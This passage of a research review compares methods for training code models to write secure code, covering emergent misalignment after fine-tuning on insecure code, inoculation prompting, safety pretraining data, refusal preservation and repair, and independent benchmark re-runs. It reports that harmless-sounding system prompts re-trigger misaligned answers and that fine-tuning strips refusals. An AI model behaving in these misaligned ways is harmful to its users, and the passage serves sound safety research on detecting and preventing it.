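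In those mixtures, only the insecure examples involved code, so the presence of code signalled when to behave badly. A few mislabelled programs among thousands of secure ones provide no such signal, and their effect may be much smaller. Exploit tests on the programs a model will be trained to imitate would reduce the uncertainty.

Other ways to make insecure data safer also have gaps. Further training on 10,000 harmless chat examples brought GPT-4o's misalignment close to zero on ordinary questions and to 0.41% with the Python format. Adding a teaching purpose to the requests worked on ordinary questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

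Some developers need a model that writes insecure code, for example to create exercises for a security course. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the last saved version without a significant effect had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

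Betley and colleagues had concluded from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that early stopping was not a simple remedy, because the model was still improving at the task after misalignment appeared. The two findings are partly compatible, since stopping early does give up some performance. Early stopping may also leave hidden problems, because the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

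### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to show an unwanted trait during training, then leaving out that instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) demonstrates this with training answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but often still uses capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

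For insecure code, the system prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. A more specific prompt describing an assistant that makes subtle coding errors but is otherwise harmless also worked. A similar prompt that didn't mention the errors failed, so the instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour.

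The method is easy to apply because it needs no new examples and no change to the loss. But the developer must know which trait to name, and inoculation can interfere with learning the desired trait. For example, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capital letters.

Inoculation also doesn't make the code secure. Models inoculated with the "evil assistant" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, because it targeted only the broader misbehaviour. Inoculation can therefore contain the side effects of insecure examples, but it can't replace training on secure ones.

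Some prompts bring the misbehaviour back. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" could do this, although it doesn't ask for harmful behaviour in general. Dubiński and colleagues used harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", to get misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models. The same prompts didn't produce misaligned answers from the original model or from one trained on secure code.

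Inoculation may work better when a model trains on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers and about 22% if it had trained on another model's. When they instead used a prompt that was similar to the inoculation prompt or opposite in meaning, they observed no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. In a similar test, the benefit of training on a model's own answers was substantial for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B.

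### Safety data in pretraining

Maini and colleagues put safety examples into pretraining so that safe behaviour would not depend on a small final stage of training. They scored web text for harm and used a language model to rewrite much of the harmful material with context and explanations. They turned the worst of it into conversations, on subjects including malware and hacking, in which an assistant refuses and gives reasons. They also wrote educational texts on why such behaviour is harmful.

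They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations, gave them the usual safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. The attack success rates after the mathematics were:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
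| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

The tags are special tokens that the team scattered through harmful passages. When the trained model writes an answer, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to a tag. Adding the tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at around 30%, so the model apparently has to learn them early.

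Before the mathematics training, all the models had attack success rates near zero, so a test at that point would have shown no benefit from the new data. Filtering out harmful text may have made no difference to safety. It appeared to make the model less safe, but only by five points, and Fraser and colleagues saw larger differences between runs of the same recipe.

Only a developer who pretrains a model can use this method, and it required about 100 billion tokens of synthetic text. The search also adds computation whenever the model writes an answer. Maini and colleagues did not test models larger than 1.7 billion parameters or later fine-tuning on harmless code. Their results concern harmful requests, so it remains untested whether pretraining on explanations of insecure code would help secure coding survive later fine-tuning.

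### Preserving or repairing refusals

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals seems to leave its recognition of harmful requests largely intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state, at the point where the answer begins, from the safe Llama model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the last layers turned recognition of a harmful request into an answer.

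Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to protect this process during later training. They first find the directions in the safe model's internal states that are associated with refusing. They then freeze the model and train small edits to those states, using the loss

L = L_task + λ ∑ ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here h is an internal state before the edit and h̃ is the state after it. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit moves a state by 3 along those directions and by 4 along others, the penalty is 9λ. The movement of 4 adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can use it to learn the new task.

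In the main test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 70.5% after LoRA and 0.85% after RefusalGuard. However, RefusalGuard also lowered accuracy on GSM8K compared with LoRA, from 76.0% to 67.0% for Llama and from 70.5% to 60.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

The safety result may be weaker than the attack success rate suggests. The same comparison includes what appears to be the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score, which for Llama on AdvBench is 21% with RefusalGuard and 67% with LoRA. Both measures favour RefusalGuard, but a 21% share is hard to reconcile with fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding.

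A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model must also choose to use the method, since the original developer can't enforce it. Asif and Amiri designed the method to preserve refusals, and it has no term that protects secure coding. It may do little against emergent misalignment, which can occur in models that still refuse.

The easiest remedy to try on a coding model is to repair refusals after fine-tuning. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, after a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, although one version of Llama dropped 10.6 points on a reading test. The developer should include malicious coding requests in the safety examples and check over-refusal before and after the repair.

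### Tests to repeat after every round of training

These studies measured refusals and general misbehaviour, not whether a model trained to write secure code continues to do so. A developer has to test that separately, before and after each round:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Joint score for each language and weakness | Loss of secure or working code |
| Malicious requests for code and for knowledge, scored separately | Loss of refusals |
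| Harmless security requests | Over-refusal, especially after a repair |
| Open questions unrelated to code | Emergent misalignment |
| The same questions in code format and with the product's own system prompt | Misalignment that plain questions miss |

Chance can change the result considerably. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests after the same training on Dolly, depending only on the random seed. A developer comparing training recipes should therefore train several copies with each one. For a single finished model, sampling every prompt several times is enough to show how much its answers vary.

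Detecting rare failures also takes many samples. At the 0.41% rate that remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 harmless examples, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Asking each of the eight open questions 100 times would give 800 answers, just above that number.

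## Comparing trained models on independent tests

Most of the gains described so far come from tests run by the methods' own developers. Another team can download the trained model and run new tests on it, which shows whether the published result holds, or apply the training recipe to a different model, which shows whether the method works on other models. A poor score after retraining may only mean that the second team chose bad settings, so readers need to know which check a paper made.

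### Knowing the rules and writing secure code

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), which Patir and colleagues published in June 2026, compares several training methods on the same tests. The researchers have no training method of their own to favour. They first asked whether models write insecure code because they don't know the rules.

The test is based on 456 rules from two public guides, OWASP's for web software and CERT's for C and C++. A language model turned these rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. One question describes a page that returns another user's profile without checking permissions, and the model being tested has to pick the cause from two options.

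The four main systems were Qwen2.5-14B, versions of it trained with SafeCoder and PurpCode, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Their average scores ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the guide. Questions about why a C or C++ rule matters were the hardest. SafeCoder's scores were within a point of the original Qwen model's, and PurpCode's were slightly lower on the web rules. Any changes these methods make to the model's code don't seem to come from teaching it the rules.

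The same four systems had joint scores of 30.3% to 60.5% on CWEval and 3.8% to 34.2% on BaxBench. Patir and colleagues subtract the joint scores from the knowledge scores and report average gaps of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 points on BaxBench. The sizes of these gaps mean little because the knowledge and joint scores are on different scales. A system that guessed would get half the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a working web application.

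The individual failures are better evidence that a model can learn a rule and still not follow it. In one task, the SafeCoder model had to write code that put a user's text into a web response header. A line break in that text would let an attacker add their own headers. The model's code validated the text, but only by checking that it was valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, which allows line breaks. In another task, its code put a user's text into a web page without escaping it, the same flaw as in the welcome page.

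Adding the relevant rules to the prompt doesn't reliably close the gap either. When Patir and colleagues did this, the share of working code that was secure rose by 12.4 points on average, but the share of all code that was both working and secure fell by 1.1 points because less of the code worked.

Across ten models, those with higher knowledge scores also tended to have higher joint scores on CWEval (a rank correlation of 0.71). But nine had knowledge scores between 88.2% and 92.3%, while their joint scores ranged from 29.4% to 60.5%. A quiz on secure coding is therefore a poor way to choose between current models. The correlation also may not mean that one ability causes the other, since generally stronger models may do better on both tests.

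### SafeCoder and PurpCode on the same tests

Patir and colleagues drew one answer per task from each version of Qwen2.5-14B. They also tried a security reminder and the self-criticism prompt on the untrained model:

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | CWEval, works | CWEval, joint | BaxBench, works | BaxBench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Untrained, with reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
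| Untrained, with self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |

The joint scores on CWEval's 119 tasks correspond to 49 successes for the untrained model, 48 for SafeCoder and 36 for PurpCode. SafeCoder made no measurable difference there. PurpCode scored lower almost entirely because more of its programs didn't work. About 59% of its working programs were secure, which is close to the share before training.

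On BaxBench, SafeCoder raised the number of secure, working applications from 15 to 33 out of 392. The increase is probably not due to chance, although the 392 tasks repeat 28 scenarios in different frameworks and so provide less evidence than 392 unrelated tasks would. An appendix gives SafeCoder's rate of secure, working applications as 4.8%, but only 8.4% (33 of 392) is consistent with the other columns in the main results. Self-criticism, which needs no training, produced 29 secure, working applications.

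The largest gain in the study also came without training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini went from 60.5% to 91.6% on CWEval and from 34.2% to 41.8% on BaxBench when it worked as an agent. It had no access to the results of the exploit tests. The ability to run and correct its own code probably helped, but an agent also uses more computation than a model that answers once, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

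### Rival teams' re-runs

Three papers on newer training methods also include tests of older ones. This table puts their CWEval results beside those from *SoK*. The scores from Wu and colleagues, who developed SecCoderX, are Effective Safety Rates, which give partial credit. The others are joint scores:

| Tester | Starting model | Tasks | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
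| *PurpCode* | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Python | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| *SoK* | Qwen2.5-14B | Python | 60% | 56% | – | 28% |
| *SoK* | Qwen2.5-14B | All | 41.2% | 40.3% | – | 30.3% |
| Wang, Mündler and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | All | – | – | – | 30.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Code Llama 7B | All | 19.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | All | 30.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | – |
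| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | All | 32.9% | 16.0% | 25.0% | – |

The researchers had an interest in the outcome, and in all three papers their own method comes out ahead overall. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team may spend months tuning its own method and then run a rival's with the published settings, which the rival chose for other models.

The PurpCode team's re-run of ProSec is more believable because one of ProSec's developers helped set it up, and because the team reported that ProSec beat PurpCode on CWEval, though only by one task out of 25.

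### Why SafeCoder's scores disagree

SafeCoder scored 20.0% in the PurpCode team's test, which covers only Python, and 40.3% across all five languages in *SoK*. The difference in languages doesn't explain the gap. SafeCoder scored 56% on Python alone in *SoK*, so comparing the same tasks makes the gap larger.

The test set-up explains part of the difference in results. Even the untrained models differed, with 12 successes out of 25 for the PurpCode team and 15 in *SoK*. The PurpCode team started from a variant of Qwen2.5-14B built for very long inputs and added safety rules to the system prompt, while *SoK* used the standard variant and the benchmark's default settings.

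The retraining probably matters more. SafeCoder training cut the HumanEval+ score of the PurpCode team's version by 31 points. In *SoK*, the trained model wrote working code for 78 of the 119 CWEval tasks, compared with 82 before training. The two SafeCoder models evidently came from very different training runs. *SoK* doesn't describe how its version was trained, so readers can't tell why that training reduced performance less.

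In Wu and colleagues' tests, SafeCoder training lowered HumanEval+ pass@1 from 75.0% to 54.3% for the smaller Qwen model and from 79.9% to 62.1% for the larger one, but raised it from 26.0% to 34.9% for Code Llama. SafeCoder was designed as part of a model's first instruction tuning, whereas Wu and colleagues applied it to models that were already instruction-tuned. Its ordinary coding examples may have been better than those Code Llama had learned from and worse than those used to train the Qwen models. If so, much of the Qwen models' decline comes from outdated coding examples and not from the security pairs. Retraining the Qwen models with the same security pairs and newer coding examples would test this.

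The original claim that SafeCoder barely reduces coding ability may therefore be true of the models its developers tested, but it doesn't hold for several newer ones.

### ProSec and PurpCode in other hands

ProSec's results are also mixed. In the PurpCode team's test, it raised the joint score by two tasks and slightly improved general coding. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it lowered the Effective Safety Rate of all three models.

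One of those three tests was unfair to the method. No ProSec version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was available, so Wu and colleagues used the published dataset of Code Llama's mistakes instead of the model's own mistakes. This mismatch can't fully explain the poor results, since the smaller Qwen model declined even more, and Code Llama declined with data made for it.

The difference in languages may explain some of the conflict. The PurpCode team tested only Python, while Wu and colleagues tested five languages, and ProSec never checks whether its preferred answers work in any of them. The choice of metric may also matter. After ProSec, Code Llama was as likely as before to solve a HumanEval+ problem in one try (pass@1 stayed at 26.0%) but much less likely to solve it in ten (pass@10 fell from 57.3% to 34.8%). Its answers had probably become less varied, which a test that reports only pass@1 would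 miss.

PurpCode scored lower in other teams' tests than in its own. Its developers reported joint scores on Python of 52.0% for the 14B model and 48.0% for the 32B model. *SoK* found 28% on Python for the 14B model. SecPI's developers, Wang, Mündler and colleagues, found 30.9% across all languages for the 32B model. Two teams with different set-ups both measured about 30% for PurpCode on the full benchmark, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

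These results don't prove that PurpCode's training made the models worse. PurpCode was trained with a safety reminder in the system prompt and may do worse without one. It also writes an analysis before its code, which could cause errors in a program that extracts the code for testing. Publishing the failed answers would show whether they were refusals, extraction errors or broken programs.

Another problem with the SecPI comparison is that it has no result for the untrained model that PurpCode-32B started from. SecPI's trained QwQ 32B scored 62.2% on CWEval, about twice PurpCode's 30.9%, but QwQ had already scored 48.2% before SecPI training. Most of the difference therefore comes from the choice of starting model. On BaxBench, PurpCode-32B scored 18.4%, higher than the 17.3% of one of SecPI's two trained models of the same size, although SecPI's summary of the results suggests otherwise.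 PurpCode's applications were secure less often, but more of them worked.

### Best-of-n sampling as a baseline

A method that calls the model several times may do better only because it gets more tries. The simplest way to use extra calls is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same request and a program called a ranker picks one.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are both working and secure. With eight independent answers, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The ranker still has to find it. If p is the share of good answers, and the ranker approves a good answer with probability a and a bad one with probability b, then the chance that a randomly chosen approved answer is good is

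p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If 30% of a model's answers are good, and a ranker approves 95% of the good answers and 60% of the bad ones, then 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or about 40%, of the approved answers are good. This ranker misses most flaws, but it would still raise the joint score by ten points with no training. A new method that needs eight calls should have to beat that 40%, not the original 30%.

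*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) made this comparison on a large scale. It begins with a review of 628 studies on making generated code more secure, readable or efficient. Only 70 of the studies measured any of these qualities besides the one they were trying to improve. For nearly three in ten of the techniques with a reported gain, the studies did not report whether the code still worked.

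Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls (four, eight or sixteen). Best-of-n ranked answers partly by a static analyser's findings, so the fairest measures are those the ranker didn't use, including CWEval and BaxBench. On these, best-of-n matched or beat each of five other techniques (quality prompts, planning, self-revision, a reviewing agent and retrieval of examples) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of the gain from such techniques over a single answer therefore comes from the extra calls.

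In a second experiment, Kadam compared 66 prominent techniques with best-of-n on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By raw score, 51 improved on a single answer. Only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the 95% interval, and 22 did worse. If none of the techniques were really better than best-of-n, one or two of the 66 comparisons (about 2.5%) would still look like clear wins by chance.

The remaining 43 techniques performed too similarly to best-of-n to tell apart. Some may have small real advantages that the experiment couldn't detect, and others might do better on a different model. The 66 techniques also include some for readability and speed, so the result doesn't reflect security training alone.

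### What the re-evaluation found about security training

The training methods in Kadam's main experiment clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of issues their own analysers counted, and had no clear advantage on CWEval or BaxBench. In the larger comparison, security techniques reduced alarms far more often than they raised the share of code that was both working and secure. Wu and colleagues, who had no rival method to promote, found the same pattern when they re-tested ProSec and SafeCoder.

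Training can still be worthwhile when it only ties with best-of-n, because it is a one-time expense, while best-of-eight needs eight answers every time someone uses the model. A developer should also compare a single answer from the trained model with the best of eight from the untrained one. If the scores are equal, training is cheaper for a model with many users. A code editor that has to complete a line within a fraction of a second may not have time to generate eight answers.

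With best-of-n, drawing more samples lowered the share of code that passed hidden tests on two of the four models. A likely reason is that the ranker ranks code with few alarms higher, so more samples give it more chances to select a program that raises few alarms but doesn't work.

The re-evaluation also raises a doubt about HumanEval, which many of the studies use to check that training hasn't harmed a model's coding ability. On the two strongest models, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed the score by more than the margin of error. Models have probably seen HumanEval's problems during training, so a lower score may partly mean that they recall fewer memorised answers. Forgetting memorised answers can't explain all the damage to SafeCoder's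 models, because Wu and colleagues also found that less of the code those models wrote worked on CWEval's security tasks.

### A checklist for reading a new paper

The first step is to convert percentages into numbers of tasks. One task is worth four percentage points on CWEval's Python section, 0.8 on all of CWEval and about a quarter of a point on BaxBench. A gain of one or two tasks from a single training run is too small to rely on.

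| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Joint score | The share of all tasks whose code both works and is secure, with the untrained model's score beside it. |
| Executed tests | Exploit tests that played no part in training or in choosing the final version. |
| Held-out shifts | Separate scores for languages, weaknesses and wordings absent from training. In the January 2026 audit by Tessa and colleagues, changing only the comments lowered scores. |
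| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless security requests, counted separately from irrelevant answers and broken code. |
| Equal compute | Best-of-n from the untrained model with the same number of calls, and the cost of training reported alongside. |
| Independent replication | A test of the released model by a team with no competing method, using the prompt format the model was trained on. For a retrained version, the paper should also give the starting model, data and settings. |
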